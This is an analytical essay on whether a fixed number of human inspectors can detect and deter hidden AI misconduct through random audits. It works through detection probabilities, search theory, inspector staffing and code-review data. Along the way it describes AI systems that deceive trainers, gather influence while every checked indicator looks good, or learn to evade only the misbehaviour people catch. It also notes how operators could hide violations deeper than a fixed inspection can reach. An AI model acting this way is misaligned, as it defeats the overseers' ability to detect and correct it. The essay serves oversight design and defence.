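# Can a fixed number of human inspectors keep up with a growing AI economy? The arithmetic of audit coverage and deterrence

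## Hidden AI activity and the proposal to inspect it at random

Random inspection can enforce rules on activity that is too large to watch in full. An authority picks a small share of cases at random, examines them closely and punishes the violations it finds. Since nobody knows in advance which cases it will pick, anyone who breaks the rules risks being caught. Tax authorities rely partly on this principle when they audit a small share of returns. The same method could apply to AI systems as they take over more economic work, but it is harder to use there because people often see only the reported results of an AI system's work, and AI activity can grow much faster than the number of people able to inspect it.

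### What people can and cannot check

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), divides what an AI system might know into accessible and inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if people can check it at least once while training the system, or if a system trained on checkable facts supplies it as a by-product. For example, a model that learns to predict tomorrow may also predict next month, though Christiano doubts that anyone can rely on this.

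Bank customers, for example, can read the balance on a statement, but how much money they really have depends on who controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend from it. Anyone can see what a computer screen displays. It is harder to tell whether an intruder has taken over the computer, since the intruder may also control the display. The owner of a factory machine will find out tomorrow whether it still runs, but may not know that a crack is spreading inside one of its parts.

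Asking the AI system does not settle the matter. A capable system probably holds a lot of inaccessible information, because information about what is really happening helps it predict what people will see. But trainers can only reward answers that look right to them, so the system can be rewarded either for reporting what it has worked out or for giving the answer it predicts they will like. Christiano argues that the second approach does at least as well on any check people can run, and sometimes better, because the truth occasionally looks wrong.

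This becomes dangerous if inaccessible facts are also useful. Christiano compares this to a company that makes decisions only from quick experiments on easily measured numbers. It would erode everything it could not measure, such as customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and lose to competitors who knew more. AI systems that can plan with inaccessible facts would have a similar advantage over people who cannot. If some of those systems pursued long-term goals of their own, they could gain money and influence while every indicator that people check still looked good. Christiano calls the argument informal and thinks its gaps may well leave room for a solution.

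Christiano (2023), in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes the kind of economy where the worry would matter most. AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades, and few humans understand the most important domains. The less people understand about how a system makes decisions, the more they have to train and judge it on measured outcomes. Christiano puts the probability of the failures described in the talk at tens of percent, well short of very likely. The *unmeasured region* is the part of AI activity whose real effects people do not routinely observe or check, whatever its reported results.

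### The case for inspecting at random

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it ends badly, because nobody has to watch the whole unmeasured region. People could pick a few deployments at random and give specialists full access to the logs, code and hardware, with enough time to find out what happened. A false display that fools a computer's ordinary user may not fool a forensic team that has removed the disk. Such inspections would expose some hidden misconduct directly and deter much of the rest, because every operator and every AI system would face some chance of being inspected.

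The deterrence half of this reply comes from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems. In the paper, a training signal "incentivizes" a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In the experiment, one AI agent solves programming problems, a second checks the solutions, and an outer program keeps adjusting the rewards of both. Hallucinated solutions fell by as much as 52% compared with the best baseline. This is decent evidence that penalties can shape what a model does, but weak evidence about rare inspections, because the checking agent reads one answer after another.

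Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a scheme closer to the sceptic's in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Auditors at an AI laboratory would choose pieces of research, some at random, and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without help from AI. A failed audit would stop the release of any system that depends on the work, and a unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. These audits test whether people understand what the AI has produced, so they would catch hidden AI conduct only indirectly, but the sampling works the same way. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

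Neither figure depends on how many contributions the laboratory makes, which is much of the appeal of sampling. Seventeen audits are enough to show that the laboratory has a problem somewhere, whether the total is a thousand or a million. But an operator deciding whether to hide something cares about the chance that inspectors will open its own case, and with 17 audits among a million cases, that chance is close to zero. A programme can therefore measure very well how common misconduct is while doing almost nothing to deter it.

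Sampling also works better against harms that build up slowly than against single irreversible acts. Christiano, in *Low Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Average behaviour over a long period matters instead, and people have time to collect data and retrain a system before the damage adds up, so a violation found six months late is still worth correcting. Finding an irreversible act that late is no use, though the prospect of inspection may deter some such acts. Low-stakes situations can also be unsafe. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand.

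### What the reply takes for granted

Inspectors can only select deployments at random from a list, so an operation that stays off the list will never be selected, however many inspectors there are. Bodkin and colleagues concede that covert research could escape their audits. They find it reassuring that frontier research needs large amounts of computing power, which a laboratory's managers already track. That tracking would not reveal activity that needs little computing power or runs outside a well-managed laboratory.

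Inspectors must also recognise a violation when they see one. In one future Christiano imagines, investigators take apart an automated factory and find huge numbers of robots and components they cannot understand. They can trace a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for. Such an inspection might last a year and establish nothing. So the sceptic needs hidden conduct to be invisible to the people who rely on the reported results but recognisable to experts with access and time. Falsified accounts and compromised servers probably meet both conditions, but a plan whose steps all look reasonable and whose harm lies years ahead probably does not.

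Detection must then lead to a penalty for the violator. Courts can fine a company. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list penalties for AI agents such as negative rewards in training, the loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion from a market. They also explain why these penalties may not reach the responsible agent. It is hard to trace a joint outcome to one agent among many, and a developer can relaunch a slightly altered copy of a punished agent, with a clean record, at almost no cost.

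In a 2023 talk, Christiano argued that if people retrain a system every time they catch it misbehaving, it may learn to behave, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that people tend to catch. Both lessons fit the training data equally well, and Christiano does not claim to know which one a system would learn. A fall in detected violations could therefore mean either that the inspection programme is working or that it has trained systems to evade it.

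The remaining assumption is that there are enough inspectors. Unlike the other three, it can be true when a programme starts and false a few years later, even if the inspectors, the penalties and the AI systems' conduct stay the same.

### Why growth is a threat

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. There are early signs of this in software. Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level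 for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. This decline suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but does not prove it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a general account of why checking might keep falling behind. Their model lines up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest and gives each a position i between 0 and 1. Having an AI agent do task i costs

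cost to automate = i / K

where K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. Having a person check the result costs

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the wage, t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is the checker's stock of experience. The delay t runs from milliseconds, for an error that a compiler catches, to years, for a venture capital investment. Long delays are expensive in the model even when the checking itself takes little work, because the checker remains answerable for the result the whole time.

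Agents take over a task when automating it costs less than the wage, so the share of tasks they can do cheaply is w × K, up to a maximum of 1. People can afford to check a task when verifying it costs less than a fixed budget. This condition does not depend on K. Suppose agents can cheaply do 30% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%. If computing power and knowledge grow until K doubles, and then doubles again, the agents' share rises to 60% and then to 100%, while the share that people can afford to check stays at 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares the measurability gap. In this example, it goes from minus 20 percentage points to plus 10 and then to plus 50.

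The gap is only a rough gauge of danger, because it shrinks when people can check tasks that agents cannot do. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a category Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms still have a reason to deploy agents there, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk.

Human capacity to check AI work may even shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and in the model the stock of experience S decays unless people keep working or practising. If agents take the junior jobs, fewer people become senior enough to check the agents. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment, found by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

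Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate their theoretical model to data, so it gives no estimate of how wide the gap is now or how fast it is growing. Its central result also follows almost directly from its assumptions. If computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of human checking, work will grow faster than people can check it. They allow for ways to avoid this, such as tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to read, and they warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check.

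A wide gap would not refute the sceptic either. In the model, people either can or cannot afford to check a task, but random inspection requires checking only a fraction of cases. If a proper check costs twenty times what people are willing to spend per case, they can still check one case in twenty. The sceptic's argument weakens when the number of cases grows but inspector hours stay fixed, because each doubling of cases halves the share that can be checked, from one in twenty to one in forty and then one in eighty.

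### The terms of the question

Calculating whether such fractions are enough requires a few definitions. A *unit of activity* is anything inspectors can select at random, such as one deployment or one month of an agent's work. A *violation* is hidden conduct in a unit that inspectors would count as a breach if they inspected the unit adequately. The *audit rate*, a, is the share of units that inspectors examine in a year.

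*Depth* is the number of hours inspectors spend on one inspection. It distinguishes inspection from routine oversight. Idowu and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring, the regular observation of activity for warning signs, from auditing, a deeper forensic examination. The *find probability*, q, is the chance that an inspection of a given depth finds a violation if there is one. More depth should raise q, but it uses hours that could have gone to other units.

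The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a given violation comes to light within a year. Under random inspection,

p = a × q

If inspectors examine 5% of units and find half of the violations in those units, p is 2.5%, and a violator escapes 39 times out of 40. The *penalty* is what a violator loses when caught, whether that is money, access or the right to operate. Deterrence depends on both p and the penalty. A 2.5% chance of being caught might deter someone with much to gain if they could lose everything, but not if the penalty is a small fine.

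The question is whether the threat of detection still deters when the number of units grows and the budget of human hours stays fixed.

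## Counting the activity and the inspector hours

Calculating an audit rate requires counting both inspections and units. The number of inspections depends on how many people can do the work and how long each inspection takes. The number of units depends on what the inspectorate decides to count and how much of it the inspectorate knows about.

One running example will carry the calculations from here on. An inspectorate employs 100 inspectors, who each have 1,500 hours a year for inspections, so T is 150,000 hours. An inspection takes 50 hours, which allows 3,000 inspections a year. The inspectorate's list contains 60,000 units, each of them one deployment of an AI system for a year. The audit rate is

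a = 3,000 / 60,000 = 5%

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real inspectorate.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose the 60,000 deployments belong to 600 firms, and each deployment completes 1,000 agent runs a year (a run is one task an AI agent carries out from start to finish). If the inspectorate sampled runs instead of deployments, it would inspect 3,000 of 60 million, an audit rate of 0.005%. It could also sample firms, visit each one five times a year and report an audit rate of 100%.

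Even with a 100% audit rate, inspectors will miss most of what happens in a firm with 100 deployments and 100,000 runs, because five visits give them only 250 hours there a year. A larger unit raises the audit rate a but lowers the find probability q, so the detection probability p = a × q may hardly change. A regulator's claim that it audits every major AI company therefore doesn't show how likely a violation is to be detected.

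A very small unit, such as a single transaction, rarely reveals a violation by itself. To establish that an invoice is false, an inspector has to compare it with deliveries, contracts and other invoices, which amounts to inspecting the whole deployment.

Inspectors could also draw an hour of chip time at random and investigate whatever was running, which would make large operations more likely to come up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. About 2,130 of the 3,000 inspections would therefore fall on those five companies' chips, compared with 25 if inspectors visited 600 firms five times each. But chips are often used by someone other than their owner, so inspectors would still have to trace the user. OpenAI, for example, rents its computing power, mainly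 from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Inspectors would also almost never draw a fraud that needs little computing power.

Bodkin and colleagues' audits of AI research avoid some of these problems by having auditors pick a "contribution", a unit defined by its purpose and effect rather than its size. It might be a new training recipe or a completed experiment, and it might include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. These count as one contribution because particular people directed the work, accepted the results and have to answer for them. A similar unit would probably suit a wider programme. It should be small enough to examine properly in one inspection and have an identifiable party who would bear the penalty. The inspectorate should also decide for itself where each unit begins and ends. Otherwise an operator could merge ten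 deployments into one, and inspectors would have ten times as much to examine in the same 50 hours.

### Activity missing from the list

Since inspectors can never draw an unlisted deployment, its detection probability is zero. If the list covers a share k of all units, and violations are equally common on and off it, the average detection probability is

p = k × a × q

A list that covers only half of all activity halves the result. The true figure is probably lower still, since anyone planning a violation has a reason to stay off the list. Even a list of 90% of all deployments could include very few of the violations.

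Legal rules partly determine which AI systems a register lists. A document from the Council of the EU describes a European Commission proposal to lighten registration for some AI systems used in high-risk areas. The change would apply where a provider has concluded that its own system is not high-risk because it does only narrow or procedural tasks. This may be a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but the more a register relies on operators' own judgement, the less useful it is for sampling.

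An inspectorate can estimate what is missing from its list by comparing the list with a total from an independent source. Epoch AI does this for data centres, comparing the sites it has documented with an estimate of the world's stock of AI chips. It bases that estimate on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At the end of March 2026, the documented sites held computing power equal to 5.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 26% of the worldwide total of 20.2 million, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. By September, the list had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An inspectorate with this list would know that more than half of the computing power lay outside it, though Epoch may simply not have documented the other sites yet,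 so they are not necessarily hidden.

Electricity use offers another check, because chips cannot run without power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips sold up to then needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. If registered sites accounted for only 6 gigawatts of this, about 40% would be missing from the register. An inspectorate could also compare what AI companies earn from business customers with what registered operators say they spend.

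These comparisons measure the gap in chips, gigawatts or money, which may differ from the gap in deployments. They also show how much is missing but not where it is. If a listed data centre hosts an unlisted deployment, the chip and electricity totals still match. A list of the leading AI laboratories would not be enough either, since Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by them.

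Inspectors can estimate the total number of deployments from two overlapping lists, as ecologists do when counting animals. Suppose a payment company's records show 10,000 deployments, and 6,000 of them are also on the inspectorate's list of 60,000. The official list then seems to cover about 60% of deployments, which puts the total near 100,000 and the true audit rate at 3% instead of 5%. The method assumes that a deployment's presence on one list is unrelated to its chance of appearing on the other. Operators who hide will try to avoid both, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The running example assumes a complete list, which favors the inspectors.

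### What an inspector's hours go on

Forty hours a week for 52 weeks is 2,080 hours. In the example, 580 of these go to holidays, illness, training and administration, which leaves 1,500.

Bodkin and colleagues have planned a trial of their audits at an AI laboratory, which offers a comparison for the length of an inspection. Two auditors would complete 22 audits in about three months. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to take about 1,000 auditor hours, or about 45 per audit. The central meeting of each audit lasts ninety minutes, so it takes up three of those 45 hours if both auditors attend. Most of the rest is spent reading code, specifications and experiment records, following the laboratory's work and writing the report. The laboratory's own staff would spend about 150 hours on the whole trial.

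The estimate leaves out onboarding, which takes each auditor about two weeks. At 40 hours a week, this adds 160 hours and brings the average to 53 hours per audit. Auditors who stayed for years would spread those hours over many more audits. However, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rotate so that new people periodically examine each team's work, and every rotation requires more onboarding.

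The 45 hours is the planned time for finding out whether people understand their own work, and nobody has yet run this trial. Inspectors looking for something that an operator or an AI system has deliberately hidden would probably need longer, so the 50 hours in the running example may be too low.

Inspectors also have to deal with what they find. In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, a team that fails an audit can appeal, and auditors must later check that it has fixed the problem. If a share f of inspections leads to follow-up work, and each follow-up takes h hours, then

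inspections per year = T / (depth + f × h)

Suppose one inspection in ten leads to 100 hours of follow-up. The average time per inspection rises from 50 hours to 60, and the number of inspections falls from 3,000 to 2,500. More violations mean more follow-up, so a programme inspects least when violations are most common, unless someone else does the follow-up. The 50 hours in the example are meant to include an average amount of follow-up.

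The calculation also depends on the inspectorate being able to fill its posts. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to be as technically qualified as subject experts, and they describe the field of independent organisations that can check frontier AI as new and relatively small. Government bodies compete for the same people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two members of the EU's AI Office had moved to its British counterpart in 2025. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, recruitment in Brussels was still slow a year later, largely because EU salaries could not match private ones.

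The supply of experts could also shrink over time, as it does in Catalini and colleagues' model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to oversee them. Much of its evidence concerns users who supervise agents while doing their own work and who tire of approving one request after another. An inspector with 50 hours for one case is in a much better position. But Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and future inspectors may well train the same way.

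### How fast activity is growing

No statistic covers deployments in the unmeasured region, so their growth has to be estimated from things that people do count. Computing power is the best documented of these. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The world's total stock tripled in 2025. Some companies and sites have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, and found that the record for the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

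Usage is growing quickly too. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said outside developers and businesses were putting nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the company's models, more than four times as many as a year earlier (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

Tokens can increase fourfold without a fourfold increase in tasks. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cited an analysis in which one Google model used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, because it did much more intermediate reasoning. An inspectorate that measured its audit rate in tokens would have seen that rate fall by a factor of about 17 even if people had asked for the same work. The extra tokens might still matter because a longer record takes longer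 to read, in which case they would increase the hours per inspection rather than the number of units.

Computing power has a similar weakness as a proxy. The same chips can complete more tasks if models become more efficient, but fewer if models reason for longer. Deployments could therefore grow much faster or slower than 2.5-fold a year. It is also unclear whether such rates could last until AI systems ran most of an economy, because the supply of chips, electricity and money would have to keep up.

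### How many inspectors there are

The EU's AI Office has the sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission wants to add 38 posts. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (WTOP News, 2026) described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reported that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. National authorities also check AI systems that are already on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

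Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff at the Office, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, about half a year before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Total staff have therefore grown by about 70% in roughly a year and a half, or about 40% a year. Enforcement staff seem to have grown much less, from about 30 to about 35, although the two counts may not cover quite the same jobs.

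Even the expansion that critics want would be slower than the growth in computing power. The organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. To grow from 35 staff to 160 in four years, the Office would have to expand by about 46% a year, while sales of AI computing power are growing by about 150% a year.

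Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, though it listed just over 30 on an earlier page. It is about as large as the inspectorate in the running example, but it researches AI risks and tests leading models, often before release, rather than inspecting deployments drawn at random from across the economy. Its American counterpart will receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

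The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). How many inspector hours this will buy depends on whether the money is spent on people or computing, and on whether there are enough qualified people to hire.

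### Code and its reviewers

Open-source software is one of the few places where outsiders can count both the activity and the human attention it receives. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories on the website GitHub, belonging to 224 organisations. They included every public repository of 179 AI developers, but only the AI-related ones of 45 larger organisations. The study tracks pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before someone merges them into the project. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before agents that write whole changes were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter has between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests, and the study counts only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of submission.

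To measure output per person, Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 regular contributors who were active in all four quarters. The median contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, a rise of 183%, or about 59% a year. Output rose 202% among contributors whose work showed traces of AI use and 132% among the rest. Some of the rest probably used AI too, since several popular tools leave no trace. Stricter and looser definitions of a regular contributor gave similar results.

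The study separates pull requests with traces of AI use from those without. It puts 42 "fleet" accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, in a separate group. These accounts submit changes in bulk using automation that isn't necessarily AI.

| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a human, early 2024 | Reviewed by a human, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
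|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Among ordinary pull requests without traces of AI, the share reviewed by a human barely changed, but comments per line fell by more than half. In inspection terms, the audit rate held steady while the depth of audits seems to have declined, which tracking the audit rate alone would not reveal.

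Multiplying the comment rates by the lines of code under review shows how this happened. Outside the fleet accounts, human reviewers left about 20,000 comments on 5 million lines in March 2024, and about 37,000 comments on 21 million lines in June 2026. Reviewers did more work than before, but the code grew much faster. (The study also covered more active repositories by 2026, which inflates both totals. Comments per line fell by similar proportions in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.)

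Comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. The line counts include automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers may reasonably skip. Better code also needs fewer comments, and AI reviewers may now catch problems that humans used to point out.

The differences between types of author are less certain than the fall in comments. The gap of about eight percentage points between code with and without traces of AI disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight repositories by their number of core contributors instead of their volume of pull requests. In June 2026, humans reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in the repositories that were active throughout, compared with 20% in the full sample, so much of the apparent collapse in review comes from changes in which repositories the fleet accounts were using.

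Open-source data cannot show whether the same thing is happening inside AI laboratories. Their code is private, and much of their research is experiments and training runs that never appear as public pull requests. Laboratories have more money for careful review and more to lose from mistakes, but they also hand more of the work to AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. Leading here means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the results. Laboratories publish figures on how much their AI systems produce and how often people intervene, but no frontier laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the output.

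## Turning inspector hours into a probability of detection

The audit rate a is the number of inspections, T / depth, divided by N, the number of units. The detection probability p = a × q can therefore be written as

p = (T / depth) × q / N

Suppose that a 50-hour inspection in the running example has a 60% chance of finding a violation that is there. Then

p = (150,000 / 50) × 0.6 / 60,000 = 3%

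An operator that hides something in one deployment has a 97% chance of getting through the year undetected.

The same formula can be written as (T / N) × (q / depth). The first factor is the inspector time available per deployment, which is 2.5 hours here. The second is the find probability per inspector hour, which is 0.6 / 50, or 1.2 percentage points. The budget and the amount of AI activity determine the first factor, and the inspectors' methods determine the second.

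Very different inspection programmes can have the same p. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) models one inspector facing many potential violators. Its detection probability can mean either that the inspector checks everyone imperfectly or that the inspector checks a random share of them perfectly. A violator that cares only about its chance of being caught has no reason to prefer one to the other, but they allow different amounts of time for each inspection. Checking all 60,000 deployments would leave 2.5 hours for each, probably too little to get access to the logs.

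If a violation continues for several years and inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance of detecting it at least once in c years is 1 − (1 − p)^c, where p is the chance of detecting it in a single year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this formula to an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three audits. In the running example, a 3% annual chance of detection rises to 9% over three years and 26% over ten.

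The same work argues that raising the find probability or choosing controls better is a better way to increase detection than adding auditors. The multiplication alone doesn't support this, because raising the find probability from 0.8 to 1 would increase the probability of detection from 32% to 40%, and so would checking ten controls instead of eight. The argument depends on automated checks improving detection at almost no cost, which is plausible for missing paperwork but less so for deliberately concealed conduct.

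### How long an inspection should last

The same 150,000 hours could pay for 10,000 quick inspections or 750 very thorough ones. To compare them, split each inspection into setup time s, for getting access and learning how the deployment works, and examination time e. Then assume that

q = 1 − exp(−e / k)

where k measures how hard violations are to find. If k is 44 hours, the first 40 hours of examination find 60% of violations, and the next 40 find 60% of the remainder.

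This curve comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked on for the US Navy in the 1940s. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives it for an aircraft looking for an object at sea. The crew sees everything in a strip of width W below the aircraft, so a flight of length L sweeps an area W × L. Dividing this effort by the total area A gives the coverage. Now cut the flight path into n short pieces and scatter them independently over the area. Each piece has a chance of W × L / (n × A) of passing over the object, and the chance that all of them miss is

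(1 − coverage / n)^n

which approaches exp(−coverage) as n grows. The probability of detection is therefore 1 − exp(−coverage). At a coverage of 1, the aircraft has swept an area as large as the whole search zone, but it finds the object only 63% of the time because it has crossed some places twice and others never. In an inspection, the examination hours are the effort and k is the number of hours that would cover the deployment once, so e / k is the coverage.

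*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured example of this kind of search. The paper's system tests whether someone carried out the neural-network training they claim. The trainer commits to a set of saved checkpoints, and a verifier then picks segments of the run at random and recomputes them. If a share v of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks j segments, the chance of catching the fabrication is at least 1 − (1 − v)^j. This formula roughly matched the results on three small networks. For small v, it is almost the same as 1 − exp(−v × j), which is Koopman's curve again. If a tenth of a run is fabricated, 10 checks catch it 65% of the time and 22 checks catch it 90% of the time, provided the trainer cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose.

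The best examination time makes q / (s + e) as large as possible. At that point, another hour on the current case adds exactly as much find probability as the average hour so far, including setup, which gives the condition

exp(e / k) = 1 + (s + e) / k

With s = 10 and k = 44, the solution is about 27 hours.

| Examination hours | Total hours | Inspections a year | Audit rate | Find probability | Detection probability |
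|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 16.7% | 11% | 1.8% |
| 27 | 37 | 4,054 | 6.8% | 46% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 50 | 3,000 | 5.0% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 90 | 100 | 1,500 | 2.5% | 87% | 2.2% |
| 190 | 200 | 750 | 1.3% | 99% | 1.2% |

Moving from 50-hour inspections to the optimum raises p only from 3.0% to 3.1%. Any examination time between about 17 and 42 hours comes within 5% of the best result, because shorter inspections miss more violations but reach more deployments. The condition for the optimum doesn't depend on T or N, so the best examination time stays the same when the inspectorate hires more people or the number of deployments grows. That holds until every deployment is inspected each year, which would take about 1,480 inspectors.

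Nobody knows k for hidden AI misconduct. If violations were twice as hard to find, with k at 88 hours, p would drop to 1.8%, while the best examination time would rise only to 39 hours. The estimate of p therefore depends far more on k than on the examination time, and anyone sizing a programme should treat p as a range. Setup time also matters more than fine-tuning the examination time, since cutting setup from 10 hours to 5 would raise the best achievable p to 3.7%.

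Automated audits show a similar trade-off. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared two ways for a language model to audit records of what AI agents had done. Auditing every action caught 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs. Auditing only the actions selected by tuned rules caught 72.8% and used 69% fewer tokens. With the same number of tokens, the second method could cover about 3.3 times as many runs and catch 2.9 times as many of the unsafe ones. These were test runs and the auditor was a machine, so the percentages don't apply to human inspectors. An inspectorate could measure its own find probability by planting violations and counting how many its staff find.

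Koopman's curve assumes a rather disorganised search, and the U.S. Coast Guard treats it as a lower bound on what an organised search should achieve. The upper bound assumes a perfect sensor following evenly spaced tracks that never overlap. Detection then rises in a straight line with coverage and reaches 100% at a coverage of 1. An inspector who worked through a deployment without repetition and recognised every violation would achieve this upper bound. The best approach would then be to finish each deployment, spending 10 hours on setup and 44 on examination, and p would be 4.6%. Real inspections could also do worse than the lower bound. The Coast Guard notes that a search pattern designed for a motionless object may cover the wrong area if the object drifts, and an operator who moves records during an inspection could cause the same problem.

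### Violations that a short inspection cannot find

The optimum is flat only if every hour of examination has some chance of finding a violation. Some violations may be undetectable until inspectors have rebuilt a set of accounts or rerun a computation. Suppose a violation cannot be detected in the first 60 hours of examination, and the usual curve applies after that. Inspections of 50 hours would never find it, no matter how many were carried out.

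The 60 fruitless hours act as extra setup time, so the best depth comes from the same condition with s = 70 instead of 10. The examination should then last about 121 hours, which gives a p of 1.4%. If inspections last 100 hours in total, p is 1.2% for these violations and 2.2% for ordinary ones. This may be a sensible compromise for an inspectorate that expects both kinds, but it loses more than a quarter of the ordinary detections.

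Both AI studies found violations like this. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the language model caught ten unsafe runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the selective method's rules had skipped the action that revealed the violation, such as a software upgrade or a click in a browser. Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect fabricated training from summary statistics alone, but none of their statistical detectors rated runs that replayed genuine statistics as more suspicious than honest ones. Only recomputing parts of the run exposed them, so reading more statistics would not have helped.

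Operators can also choose how well to hide a violation. If they know that inspections always last 50 hours, they have a reason to hide it well enough that finding it would take 60. Varying the length at random would keep them from knowing how much hiding is enough, though inspectors would catch fewer ordinary violations.

### Catching a violator and discovering that violations exist

Suppose that 60 of the 60,000 deployments contain a violation, a share f of 0.1%. Each of the 60 violators has a 3% chance of being caught. The chance that the programme catches at least one of them is much higher. A random inspection finds a violation with probability f × q, or 0.06%, so over n inspections

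chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − f × q)^n

With 3,000 inspections this is about 83%. On average, the inspectors will find 1.8 violations and miss the other 58.

N does not appear in this formula. If the list grew tenfold and f stayed the same, each violator's risk would fall to 0.3%, but there would be 600 violators instead of 60, so the chance of finding any of them would not change. If the list grew tenfold but still had only 60 violators, f would fall tenfold and that chance would drop to about 16%. The sample size needed is therefore independent of population size only when the number of violations grows in proportion to the population.

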